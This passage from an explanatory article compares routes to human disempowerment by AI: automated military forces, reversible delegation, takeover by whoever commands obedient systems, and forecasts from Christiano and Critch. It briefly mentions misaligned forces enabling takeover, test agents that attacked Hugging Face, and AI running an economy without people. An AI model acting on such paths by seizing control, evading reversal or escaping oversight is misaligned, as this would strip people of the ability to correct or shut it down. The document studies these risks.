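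Military power matters for the same reason. Once automated forces are responsible for enforcing court rulings and election results, whether these take effect depends on whom the forces obey. Misaligned forces could make a takeover possible, but even obedient ones could give whoever commands them control of the whole country.

Reversible delegation protects against both paths. It keeps r high, which gives a misaligned system less reason to misbehave, and it lets people change their minds about an obedient one. Delegation is much easier to reverse early on. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were taking a test, so the public didn't depend on them. A government that switched off the systems running its grid, ports and hospitals would disrupt services the public needs.

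### Other outcomes

A few people might gain the control that everyone else loses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. In the grid example, a president could order obedient systems to cut off power to cities that vote for the opposition. Most citizens would be as powerless as in the gradual drift with obedient systems, but someone would still be in charge, and that person might be harder to influence than a market. Better alignment could make this outcome more likely, because a would-be dictator needs an army that always obeys. One proposed safeguard is to spread data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry across several democratic countries, so that no single group controls them.

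The outcome could also differ between countries. Shulman imagined a world in which the United States and China lose control to their AI systems, Japan's AI systems remain under human control, and all three states survive side by side.

People might also adapt successfully even if they stop doing most of the work, but they would still need to be able to change what the systems do. They could use fairly well-aligned AI to build better systems, practise running essential services without AI, and agree on limits while few enough countries are involved to bargain.

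### How likely people think each path is

Few people in this debate have given separate numerical estimates for the two paths. Critch has done so twice, first in 2021 in the comments on his production web essay.

| Forecast | Outcome | Probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | People solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe | His median outcome, with no exact figure | Covers alignment failures, not every danger from AI |
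| Critch, 2021 | Competing cultures give up control of their technology until humanity dies out | At least 10% | This century, and not by choice |
| Critch, 2021 | A single AI power takes over the world | At most about 3% | Given for comparison |
| Critch, 2024 | Humanity loses control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and dies out | 35% | Most likely to become unavoidable by 2030 (28 of the 35 points), with everyone dead before 2040 |
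| Critch, 2024 | Humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and dies out | A further 50% | Only if the first AGI systems don't cause extinction; most likely to become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040 (40 of the 50 points), with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |
| Critch, 2024 | Humanity survives | 15% | Depends on what people do |

Critch's 2024 figures are personal judgements that depend on his expectation that AGI would come early. He thought it 80% likely to arrive before the end of 2029. The figures are also much higher than his 2021 ones, though the outcomes are slightly different and "at least 10%" could mean a much higher number. He also had a business interest in one of his conclusions. He wants to strengthen industries that serve people but not machines, such as healthcare and farming, and he had co-founded a healthcare company.

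The 35% and the 50% don't overlap. Critch explained in the comments on his essay that if people lose control of an early AGI system and it then builds an economy without them, he counts this under the 35%. The commenter who had asked doubted that the gradual route would have time to finish, because AI capable of running an economy without people would also make it possible to kill everyone much faster, on purpose or by accident. That would be a reason to move some of Critch's 50% to other causes of extinction, but not necessarily to lower his total. Another commenter agreed that the gradual route was probably at least as dangerous as an early loss of control, but gave both lower probabilities.

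By Critch's estimates, humanity has a 65% chance of getting past the first AGI systems and, if it does, a 77% chance of dying out gradually (50/65). If researchers removed the early danger completely and that 77% stayed the same, the total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%. Removing the gradual danger instead would reduce it to 35%. Shulman would expect research that removed the early danger to help much more, because he thinks AI that is honest with its users would also prevent most of the gradual danger.
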